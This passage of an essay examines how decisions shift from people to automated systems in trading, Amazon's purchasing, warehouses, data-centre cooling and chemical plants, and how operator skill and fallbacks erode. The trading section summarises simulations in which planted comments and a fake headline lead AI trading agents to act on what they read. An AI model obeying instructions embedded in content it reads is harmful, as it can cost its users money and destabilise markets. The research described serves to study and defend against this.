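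Circuit breakers pause trading for everyone in a market, not just for one trading firm. After the 2010 crash, American exchanges tested a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. The pause gives people time to notice and diagnose a problem, but only once the price has moved a long way. The crash did not trigger the market-wide circuit breakers that existed in May 2010.

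All these measures are operating limits, meaning bounds set by people within which a system may choose freely. A program with a $4 billion limit can still make many foolish trades below that amount. People have given up control of individual trades while still limiting the worst case, which seems sensible when nobody could have checked each trade anyway.

### AI agents that trade

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also argued in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic", referring to agents that shop and pay for people as well as agents that trade. She thought several safeguards were worth exploring, including market-wide kill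 switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash.

Her evidence about trading firms came from *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, an industry body that sets standards for wholesale markets. The review found that firms use AI mainly in small parts of larger trading systems, such as forecasting prices, and that limits on price, order size and positions sit outside the AI. FMSB considered the risks to the whole market limited for now, but expected this to change if AI became part of the controls. The review relied on discussions with FMSB's own members, who have some interest in describing their controls as sound. It also dates from February, which is a long time ago in this field.

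Amateur investors have since gone further than the professionals in that review. In September 2026 the American broker Robinhood opened AI trading agents to millions of its users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents under an earlier version for technical users, according to a Chinese news report (卜, *睡着觉也能炒股？*). The agents were carrying out nearly 30 million actions a day, or about 200 per account, though presumably many were not trades. By default the user must approve each trade. An agent can spend only the money in its own account, and the user can set a limit for each trade.

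Nobody yet knows what large numbers of such agents will do to a market, so researchers have simulated it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that averaging cancels out only independent mistakes. If N agents make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding agents shrinks only the first term. In a test of seven models, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so adding any number of similar agents would remove only about half of the variance. The errors of more capable models also tended to be more alike.

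Automated trading doesn't have to be harmful. When Ross and colleagues put AI agents into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the share's true value more closely as the proportion of AI agents rose. They then gave every agent the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI agents trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so this was partly a test of whether agents follow instructions in what they read. None of the comments disagreed, whereas real investors usually see some disagreement.

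*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) used newer models and simulated a fall about the size of the 2010 crash. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. In a separate test, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because they all sold at about the same time, each placing one order for its whole holding. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large shares didn't start in any of 300 runs with a headline. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the AI removed both effects.

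Wang and Saxena also examined 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described a way to stop trading without waiting for the AI model to respond. This is a serious omission because stopping then depends on the system that may be at fault. But these are academic designs, and a professional firm would probably split a large sale into smaller orders, as Citigroup's program did.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes contrary evidence from Federal Reserve experiments, in which AI agents copied one another less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. None of the studies it reviewed had measured herding among agents in a live market. *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements runs with the British and German central banks, is still building a simulation to observe AI portfolio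 managers.

Suppose a Robinhood user switches off approvals and tells an agent to trade overnight and avoid big losses. At three in the morning a false headline appears, and the agent sells everything. The user left the choice open, the agent made it, and the user was asleep, so the first three conditions of the test hold. The fourth is harder to judge, because the user owned the account and knowingly let the agent trade. But like the paint shop's manager, they may not have known everything they were delegating, including the decision whether to believe an unconfirmed story. The user can lose only the money in the account, but that doesn't limit how far the price falls if thousands of other agents sell on the same headline.

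## Purchasing and logistics: when overriding the system needs a reason

Buying inventory is slower than trading shares, and a buyer usually has hours or days to change an order. Amazon's buyers sometimes had information the software lacked, but they became reluctant to change its orders because their managers had made changing an order harder than leaving it alone.

### From advice to "Hands off the Wheel"

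Amazon calls its buyers vendor managers. The vendor manager for Tide worked out how much detergent each warehouse needed and when, agreed a price with Tide, and placed the orders. Software took over most of this work, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz.

In 2012 Amazon's senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to do the job at all. Ralf Herbrich joined that November as director of machine learning, and his team spent the next few years learning to forecast demand. Textbook methods worked on perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, and the methods failed on those that sold only occasionally. The team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the outcome with the human buyers' results.

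When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon added them to its buyers' tools as advice. It also ran randomised trials lasting several months, starting with media products, in which algorithms managed some items and people managed others. Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, the company's own history, says people could override the algorithms but rarely did. Around 2014, when someone at a high-level meeting suggested fully automating these categories, someone else answered, "All hell will break loose." The leaders went ahead, and by Amazon's account costs fell and products were in stock more often.

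In 2015 the programme became "Hands off the Wheel". Senior managers set high targets for the share of retail staff's actions to be carried out without human involvement. They discouraged buyers from stepping in, and some changes needed approval from a category manager, a post Kantrowitz compares to a chief executive's. *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, adds that anyone who overrode the software had to justify it.

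Suppliers also lost their human contact. A manufacturer used to call its vendor manager to get a product into a "lightning deal", a short sale on Amazon's site. From about 2016 it logged in to a portal instead, and the portal determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many units it would buy.

### What it costs to disagree

In one example from Bloomberg's report, a brand would tell Amazon about a coming marketing campaign that the algorithm had no information about, and the buyer would increase the order. Buyers could do this easily at first, but later had to give a reason to managers who wanted fewer such changes.

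Suppose the software orders 1,000 units of a toy, and a buyer who hears about a television campaign for it considers ordering 500 more. If the campaign works, the extra toys earn £4 each, or £2,000. If it flops, clearing them loses £2 each, or £1,000. On average the firm gains from the bigger order if the campaign has more than a one-in-three chance of working.

The buyer has different things at stake. Suppose a success earns the buyer £20 worth of credit with the boss, a failure loses £60 worth of standing, and writing the justification takes £15 worth of effort. If p is the chance that the campaign works, the buyer gains from overriding only when 20p − 60(1 − p) − 15 is above zero, which requires a p of about 94%. A buyer who is 80% sure therefore leaves the order alone, and the firm gives up £1,400 on average. If a senior manager also has to approve the change, and asking takes another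 £10 worth of effort, even a buyer who is certain the campaign will work won't ask.

The buyer faces no penalty for leaving the order alone, because people will blame the forecast if the toy sells out. The buyer thinks the software is wrong, so they don't have automation bias. The paperwork is not the main obstacle, since even with no form to fill in, the buyer would have to be 75% sure of being right before changing the order. A failed change would hurt them three times as much as a successful one would help.

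The firm may never find out how many sales it lost. If 1,500 customers want the toy and Amazon has stocked 1,000, the records show 1,000 sales, exactly as forecast. Unless the software allows for the days when the toy was out of stock, next year's forecast will be too low as well.

Amazon had decent reasons for discouraging overrides, though. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager there from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the automated system was "a better model". In a field experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that such a retailer might let buyers choose which products to stock and let the algorithm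 distribute them among the shops. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from another large retailer, similarly found that overrides can help when there is little sales history or conditions are uncertain, but can do harm when managers are under pressure from stakeholders.

So making overrides harder can be sensible, but doing so for every product stops good overrides along with bad ones. A retailer with results like the car-parts firm's would do better to make overriding easy for new products and hard for old ones.

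Amazon's targets discouraged overrides, because a target for the share of actions without human involvement counts every override against the buyer's department, even when the override was right. The target also makes the override rate hard to interpret. In the early trials, where people could still step in, a low rate was some evidence that they agreed with the algorithm, and the comparison with human-managed products was stronger evidence. Once people must give a reason for each override, a low rate may only reflect their reluctance to write one.

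A firm can also make accepting the AI's work the harder option. In March 2026 Amazon said it would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most critical parts of its retail business, and Fortune (2026) described the message to engineers as more scrutiny for AI-assisted changes. These were changes to software rather than orders for toys.

### Fifty-eight thousand colours

Amazon's forecasting system once failed to produce predictions for some basic clothing. Herbrich thought white socks should be easy to forecast, and ordered a review of the data going into the system. According to a second excerpt from Kantrowitz's book in TheWrap, the review found that the data had 58,000 colour categories because it contained misspelled and non-standard names. Staff standardised the colours and the forecasts returned to normal.

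A human buyer who sees "wihte socks" reads "white" and carries on, making a tiny, unlisted decision almost without noticing. The forecasting system did not correct misspellings, so somebody had to discover that correcting them mattered and then do it deliberately for the whole catalogue.

Herbrich said that buyers now spend their time changing the algorithm's inputs instead of its outputs, and Kantrowitz calls them auditors. Auditors can have a lot of authority, since correcting one input may change thousands of orders, but they have to find the bad input first. Herbrich said that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles 10,000 to 100,000, though Amazon said the numbers were only an example and shouldn't be taken at face value. If they are even roughly right, a buyer now has less than three seconds a day for each product. Nobody finds the missing socks by reading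 down a list at that speed, so somebody has to be surprised that they aren't there.

### Where the buyers and their decisions went

Amazon (2020) says it intended Hands off the Wheel to automate tasks and free people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs. Kantrowitz found some support for this on LinkedIn, where many former vendor managers had become product or programme managers at Amazon, jobs that involve developing new things. One former buyer told him that some categories had gone from 12 people to three in two years, and that almost everyone he knew in retail had moved into those roles. This evidence doesn't cover everyone, but it doesn't sound like a mass dismissal.

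Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg (2025), in *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers*, considered it unclear whether AI was the reason for the first round, so the cuts don't show that the 2020 account was false. Whether the nine buyers left for better jobs or for none hardly matters for the question of control, because the number of people choosing what to buy in a category still fell from 12 to three.

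A good part of what Amazon's buyers used to decide passed to outside merchants rather than to software. These merchants sell directly to customers on Amazon's marketplace and control their own prices, pictures and descriptions. Bloomberg's sources said that the marketplace overtook the retail team in value of goods sold in 2015, the year Hands off the Wheel got its name. By 2022 about 60% of the store's sales came through a service in which independent sellers decide what to sell, how much stock to send and what to charge.

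Before the software took over, staff may also have had less control over some decisions than they seemed to. Deepak Bhatia, who runs Amazon's supply-chain software, says that by 2011 the range of products was so large that the groups managing stock had an "illusion of control".

### An open order with silent parts

Leaders announced the programme, named it and set targets for it, so it fails the fourth condition of the four-part test. When Amazon's software decides how much detergent to buy, that is not a silent transfer. But the leaders approved automating ordering in general, and they may not have had in mind the smaller choices it involved.

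The marketing campaign is one candidate. Buyers used to judge whether a brand's promises were believable, and neither Bloomberg's report nor Amazon's history mentions anyone deciding that such promises should no longer count. A buyer could still have changed the order, but the third condition is whether anyone could *and would* have, and having to justify the change made that much less likely. But leaders who discourage overrides presumably know that they will lose a few good ones, and may have accepted that loss. If so, they authorised the transfer. Amazon has also narrowed the gap since then. It says its newer forecasting model can predict jumps in demand from planned events, which should help whenever somebody has told the system about the event.

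The socks are a clearer case of silent transfer. Nobody decided that a misspelled colour should leave a product without a forecast, and nobody was likely to correct the error until Herbrich became suspicious. If the system then ordered too few socks, or none, it made a decision that nobody had given it. The transfer ended when people noticed the error and fixed the data.

The staff knew about the larger change. At a meeting about the targets, one buyer asked whether they were working themselves out of a job. People laughed, and the presenter more or less said yes.

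Suppliers knew much less. In March 2019 Amazon stopped sending weekly orders to thousands of them. One who had sold to Amazon for five years asked why and got a canned response with no explanation, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Transport Topics' *Amazon Purges Suppliers in Push to Boost E-Commerce Profits* attributed the halt to a strategy of moving suppliers to a self-service system that needed no input from Amazon's managers. Within a week Amazon told vendors that ordering would resume after a "temporary pause", according to Digiday's *Amazon walks back vendor purge*, and it later suggested that it had been looking for counterfeits. Whichever explanation is right, people at Amazon seem to have made this decision. But the supplier who got the canned response couldn't have known whether a manager or a program had dropped them, or therefore whom to argue with.

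Amazon's own staff sometimes struggle to explain what the software has done. In 2022 the company had hundreds of people answering questions from sellers and others, such as why they suddenly had more stock. Salal Humair, a vice president in Bhatia's team, said each question could take hundreds of hours of work. Amazon keeps full formal control of these systems, but a manager who needs weeks to learn why an order went out can't do much about that order.

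### Software that supervises

People still do much of the physical work in warehouses and delivery vans, but software has taken over parts of the supervisor's job. It can assign each worker's next task, set the pace and measure performance.

The best-documented example comes from France, where the data protection regulator, CNIL, inspected two Amazon warehouses in November 2019 and fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million in December 2023. Workers there carried handheld scanners that also produced data about them. One indicator recorded when a scanner had been inactive for more than ten minutes, and another recorded inactivity just before and after breaks. A third, the "stow machine gun", flagged anyone who scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while putting goods on shelves. SecurityWeek reported that CNIL called the system "excessively intrusive" and said it kept workers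 under constant pressure.

France's highest administrative court overturned much of this in December 2025. It held that all three indicators were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, as PPC Land explains. The court found that the 1.25-second alert was there to catch handling and storage mistakes and didn't force anyone to work at a given speed. But it agreed with CNIL that Amazon had no good reason to keep every indicator for 31 days.

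The case was about privacy and doesn't establish who decided what happened to a worker after an alert. People chose the thresholds in advance, so the alerts are rather like the airbag. Software can't easily replace a supervisor checking on a worker who has stopped, perhaps because a pallet is blocking the aisle or because they feel ill. If a manager walks over and asks, the manager is still deciding. But suppose a manager has 200 workers, can issue a warning with one click, and must write a paragraph to excuse somebody. This is the toy buyer's problem again, except that a worker now suffers if the manager doesn't object.

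Delivery drivers can face the same deterrent directly. Imagine the paint chain gives its van driver an app that sets the order of the stops and rates the driver on keeping to it. The app sends the driver to a building site at eight, but the driver knows the gate opens at nine and another customer is just around the corner. Going there first would save most of an hour, but the app would record a departure from the route, so the driver may well wait outside the gate.

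### AI agents in supply chains

Inside Retail (2025) reports that Amazon's buying systems still drive purchasing and stock placement worldwide. These systems mostly forecast and optimise, while the AI agents that companies have begun to use can also bargain.

Trumpler and colleagues mention that Walmart already uses agents from Pactum AI to automate many of its supplier negotiations. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that by July 2026 agents were negotiating terms and closing deals at scale, while companies still had to work out how much authority to give them. It would be better to settle that authority first. An agent that wins the paint chain a 3% discount by accepting delivery in eight weeks instead of two has decided how long the shops can wait, and the person who asked it for a better price may not have thought of that as part of the request.

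Job descriptions seem to be changing more slowly than expectations. *Procurement Is Buying AI and Forgetting to Redesign the Jobs* (Global Supply Chain Council, 2026) cites surveys by the research firm Gartner in which 63% of senior procurement leaders expected AI to improve performance significantly within three years, but only 25% had redesigned jobs because of it. Many of the others may not have installed much AI yet, and so may have had nothing to redesign. But if a firm installs agents without changing its job descriptions, its records will still list people as the decision-makers.

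Other projects are at an earlier stage. Amazon has announced a pilot of Project Eluna, an agent that predicts warehouse bottlenecks and recommends responses to the operations manager, who decides what to do. Trumpler and colleagues propose a score for how autonomously an agent performs each task, based on how its user delegates to it, consults it and works with it. They tested the score only in a simulation of the beer game, a teaching exercise in which each firm in a supply chain orders stock from the next. More autonomy helped firms far from the customer and harmed those close to the customer, but the link between autonomy and costs was weak. If such a score rose when nobody had approved a change, it could reveal a silent transfer, but it has not yet done so in a real company.

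Amazon now also sells agents to other firms. AWS (2026), its cloud computing business, released Amazon Connect Decisions in April. The product recommends purchase orders and stock transfers, a user approves them, and the agents then carry them out in the customer's other systems. It also ranks which problems need a person's attention, so it has some influence over which ones nobody looks at. AWS publishes testimonials on its website from customers such as the car-parts maker Valeo, whose power division says "more autonomous AI teammates" have fundamentally changed how its planners work. These testimonials are decent evidence that customers use the product, but they don't reliably show how often users reject its recommendations.

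*在数十亿个Agent运行之前，亚马逊先让Agent学会了管库存和招人* (李, 2026) reports that people are supposed to make the final decisions at first, but that agents will start handling standard, low-risk operations alone as people get used to the AI. An order for white gloss paint looks like one of these operations. The delegation is open if a manager draws up the list of low-risk operations, but less so if an operation joins the list because people have stopped objecting to it.

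An AWS vice president told Supply Chain Dive that the system learns from each action a planner takes and "spreads [it] to everyone". This could solve the toy buyer's problem, because one person's knowledge would improve everybody's orders. It could also turn a local exception into a general rule. If a planner at the paint chain delays an order for a week because of roadworks outside one shop, the system might start delaying similar orders in all nine regions. The planner had the authority to delay that one order but not to set a policy for the whole chain, and might never learn that they had set one.

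## Industrial control: wider machine control and fading human skill

Amazon's managers made it hard for buyers to overrule the software. At Google's data centres, the operators themselves pushed for the software to take over because carrying out its recommendations was too much work.

### From advice to control at Google

The pumps, chillers and cooling towers that cool a data centre's servers can be set in an enormous number of combinations. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings, which operators checked and applied by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned some good practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that applying its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked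 whether Google could get similar energy savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling of several data centres directly.

It repeats the same steps every five minutes:

1. The AI, which runs in the cloud, collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards any combination that would break the operators' safety limits, or whose effects it can't predict with enough confidence.
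4. It sends the data centre the remaining combination that should use the least energy.
5. The data centre's own control system checks those settings against a second set of limits and then applies them.

Operators can leave AI mode at any time, which returns the plant to fixed rules like those most of the industry uses. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.

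At launch the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the plants had in the past, and nine months later the saving was around 30%. These are Google's own figures, and they compare the AI with earlier years instead of with similar days under the old rules, so other changes may have contributed. Google had kept the limits on the system narrow, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen them as the technology matured.

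This transfer of control was very open. Google announced it, the operators had asked for it, and the limits were in writing. The software now chose the settings within operating limits that people had chosen.

### Writing down what must not happen

Choosing good limits turned out to be difficult. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the system, which DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The system controlled 12 settings, such as the water temperature at each chiller and the number of pumps running.

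The engineers and building managers gave the system 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. It could always keep within the limits on settings, because it controlled them directly, but keeping within the limits on readings required predicting the next 15 minutes, and the prediction could be wrong.

Like the paint clerk, the managers knew more than they could write down. They could tell immediately whether something was wrong, but they couldn't list everything that might go wrong, and nobody had ever asked them to. Some of the limits they produced contradicted one another, which left the system with no permitted settings, so it handed control back to the old rules. Engineers also noticed several times that the limits prevented the AI from doing sensible things that the old rules did, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits.

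People who correct the AI's limits when they notice problems will probably mostly loosen them, even if everyone involved is careful. A limit that is too tight makes the AI stop or save less energy, so somebody investigates, but nobody notices a missing limit until something goes wrong.

The evidence for savings is more convincing here than in Google's first account. The AI and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months, and the researchers compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though Trane had already tuned the old rules for efficiency. However, the companies that built the system also ran the test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an outside review, treats the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

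### How the limits could widen without a decision

Google's later steps would be as open as its first if someone with the authority to widen the limits approved each change. But limits can also widen through ordinary maintenance.

Suppose that over a year engineers widen the permitted range of each of the 12 settings by 10%, one at a time, to clear faults. Each change looks minor, but if the settings can vary smoothly, the range of combinations open to the system more than triples (1.1¹² ≈ 3.14). Nobody approved that total increase, even if every engineer had the authority to make their own change.

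A faulty sensor can change the effective limit even when the number stays the same. At one site, the water in the shared pipe had an upper limit of 45°F. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the pipe, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the pipe and stayed within the limit. If the pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, reading 2°F too low, the water would actually have been at 47°F, and the effective limit would have risen by 2°F without anyone changing it. Bad sensors also affect fixed rules, but a system that searches for savings is more exposed because it tends to run right up to the limit as measured by the sensor.

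The system also retrained itself every day on the latest data, so the model operators supervised in April was somewhat different from the one they had got used to in March. They had agreed to a system that learns, so this was an open delegation. But their understanding of its normal behaviour can go out of date, and then they will struggle to tell a clever new setting from a fault. One of Google's operators said it was "amazing" to see the AI use winter weather to make unusually cold water, which saved energy, but a fault might have looked equally surprising.

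### A distillation column, a gas plant and a control room

Chemical plants have gone through a similar change. *"A world's first" is now routine*, by the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, describes a plant in Yokkaichi that produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The liquid in the distillation column that separates the butadiene has to stay at a steady level. Conventional automation couldn't keep it steady when the weather changed, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

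Yokogawa first trained an AI on a simulation of the plant. Operators then entered the AI's proposed settings into the control system themselves, before the AI ran the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Several operators phoned a manager during the run to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had never thought of. They were paying attention and had an off switch, but they weren't sure they were allowed to use it. The manager says they now feel comfortable leaving the valves to the AI, though an outside observer couldn't tell whether that is well-founded trust or the start of complacency.

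The AI is still running. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that Yokogawa has since gone further at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. The companies introduced the agents in three phases, section by section, until they covered the core of the process.

Honeywell, an American competitor, is targeting a different part of the operator's job with Experion Cognition, a system it demonstrated at a Borouge petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi and launched in June 2026. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*, the system handles abnormal situations on the operator's behalf, and in pilots it predicted incidents an average of 5–10 minutes before the alarm. Honeywell offers it partly as a way to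 cope with the retirement of experienced operators. The company says its agents will let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, while each operator takes on a wider range of responsibilities.

Most of the figures for these systems come from the companies that sell or use them.

| Where | Claimed result | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | Google's comparison with its own past |
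| Two commercial buildings | 9% and 13% less energy | Alternate-day test by DeepMind, Google and Trane |
| Yokkaichi | 40% less steam | Yokogawa and its customer |
| Fadhili | 10–15% less steam and amine, about 5% less power | Early results from Yokogawa and Aramco, who were still evaluating them |
| Borouge | Up to 20% more efficient | "Potential" gains that Borouge announced after a trial |

The Borouge figure, from *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), is the weakest because it describes what the technology might achieve, not what it did. The best evidence that the Yokkaichi system works is probably that the customer kept using it, since a manufacturer is unlikely to keep a controller that spoils its rubber. In *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, a Yokogawa consultant told Chemical Processing that the plant was still using the AI in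 December 2025, almost four years after the trial, and was looking for other places to use it.

These plants aren't typical. Chemical Processing also quotes a software supplier who says many of his customers still rely on paper and walkie-talkies. By contrast, in a survey from Schneider Electric, which sells automation, 400 energy and chemical executives rated their companies' autonomy at an average of 3.52 out of 5. Executives may overestimate how autonomous their own plants are.

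### Bainbridge's ironies

Honeywell's sales pitch raises the question of what happens when the agents fail and only the less experienced operators are left. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered a general form of this question in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She starts with designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to get rid of them. The designers automate everything they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operator therefore has little to do most of the time and then has to deal with the hardest cases, with less preparation than before.

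Manual skill fades when operators stop practising. An experienced operator changes a process in a few smooth moves, but one who is out of practice drifts back towards the beginner's pattern of overshooting, correcting, and overshooting the other way. These operators also take over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people remember what they use and learn it properly only by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never develop those skills.

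Operators also need a feel for what the process is currently doing, which lasts only for a shift. Those who ran a process by hand would often come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get this feel. Someone who has spent the morning watching an automatic system doesn't have it, and there may not be time to get it in an emergency.

Even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

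Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank starts to leak 2 litres a minute, and the controller opens the inlet a little to keep the level steady. The leak grows to 10 litres a minute and then to 50, but the level on the screen doesn't change. Once the inlet is fully open, the controller can't compensate any further and the level drops. The operator then takes over a serious leak that seems to have just started. A person opening the valve by hand would probably have wondered much earlier why they had to keep opening it further.

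Bainbridge thinks checking the machine's decisions is close to impossible. A firm installs a computer because it can consider more factors than a person can, and faster. So the person can't check each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. This fits Yokkaichi, where staff say nobody can work both valves at once as the AI does.

In Bainbridge's account, operators still handle the abnormal cases, and she notes that frequent alarms give them plenty of practice at thinking about the process. If a system like Honeywell's resolves most problems before the alarm sounds, operators lose that practice too. The plant may be safer on almost every day but have operators who are less prepared when the software fails.

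Operators haven't always accepted being limited to monitoring. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Running it by hand would have kept the operators in practice, though the managers presumably saw it as disobedience.

### Do people lose the skill?

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with few measurements. Some of the best recent measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors have started to use AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination.

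*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced the AI into routine work, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations.

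That is a big drop for three months, and it may not all be loss of skill. Nobody assigned patients at random, so those who had an unassisted examination after the AI arrived may have differed from those who had one before. The season might also have mattered. Statistical uncertainty alone allows for a drop of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal,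 which was not significantly different from the starting rate. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

This is only partly reassuring. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which isn't much smaller than the drop in Poland. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill they keep using.

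The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the same weeks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that decides to give up AI, but it helps much less in a control room, where the operator must take over in the middle of a shift and the first half-hour may matter most. The Polish study is the weaker of the two, but its design is closer to the control room's situation.

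People who learn with AI may still acquire the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later, independent colonoscopies. The study used existing records and covered only six doctors, but it gives some reason to doubt that each new generation must be worse than the last. When an AI points out a growth, the trainee still practises, because they are holding the camera and looking at the screen. A trainee at Yokkaichi who watches the AI move two valves practises much less, although staff there say they have picked up new know-how from watching it.

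### What practice preserves

Skill fades unevenly, and training slows the loss. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* tested beginners a year after they had learned to stitch under a microscope. They took a median of six minutes longer than at the end of the course and dropped the needle ten times instead of twice. Even so, they kept about 76% of their gain in speed and roughly 68% of their reduction in errors, though the second figure is very uncertain.

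Other skills fade faster. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students who had learned to revive newborn babies were already getting worse after two months. Refresher courses helped in part. By the start of the second one, students began helping the baby to breathe after about 70 seconds, compared with 84 at the start of the first, but their average score on the practical test had fallen from 16.3 to 14.8. Video courses worked about as well as courses in person, so refreshers needn't be expensive. *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation* (Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues, 2019), a review of medical training, concludes that simulation is an effective way to reduce the decay.

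None of these people were running a chemical plant, and all of them were practising for a situation their teachers understood. Bainbridge points out that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. She recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies and letting operators run the real process by hand for a short time in every shift. She also concludes that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. A firm will find this hard to accept, since operators seem least necessary in those systems.

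The cost may be modest, though. If the Yokkaichi operators ran the valves by hand for half an hour in each eight-hour shift, they would give up about a sixteenth of the 40% saving in steam, or 2.5 percentage points. The total cost would be somewhat higher, because each handover could disturb the column and spoil some butadiene, but half an hour a week might be enough.

### An off switch needs a fallback

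All the systems in this section have an off switch or an equivalent. A switch gives people control only if they can accept the consequences of using it. That depends on the fallback, meaning the people, skills and equipment that can run the process without the automation.

Suppose operators suspect that an AI is mishandling a column. If they are right and leave it on, the firm loses £200,000. Taking over prevents that loss but costs £10,000 in lost production, so they should switch the AI off if they think there is more than a 5% chance that it is at fault. Ten years later, nobody on the shift has run the column by hand, and taking over would cost £150,000. Now they should switch the AI off only if they think the chance is more than 75%. They are still able and entitled to switch it off, but when they put the chance between 5% and 75%, they should now leave the AI in control where they would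 once have taken over.

In 2021 a cyberattack forced Colonial Pipeline, which carries roughly 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast, to test its fallback. On 7 May criminals locked the company's office computers, and a control-room supervisor stopped the pipeline in case the attack had spread to the systems that run it. A month later investigators had found no evidence that it had spread.

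Shutting the pipeline down was easier than running it without the computerised controls. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that many of the older workers who knew how to operate the system manually had been retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. The company did run some segments by hand, but its executives decided it would be faster to pay the ransom and restart the computerised controls. The pipeline stayed shut from Friday until Wednesday afternoon, while drivers fought in queues for petrol. Blount said in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-429* that the whole pipeline had never been down for that long.

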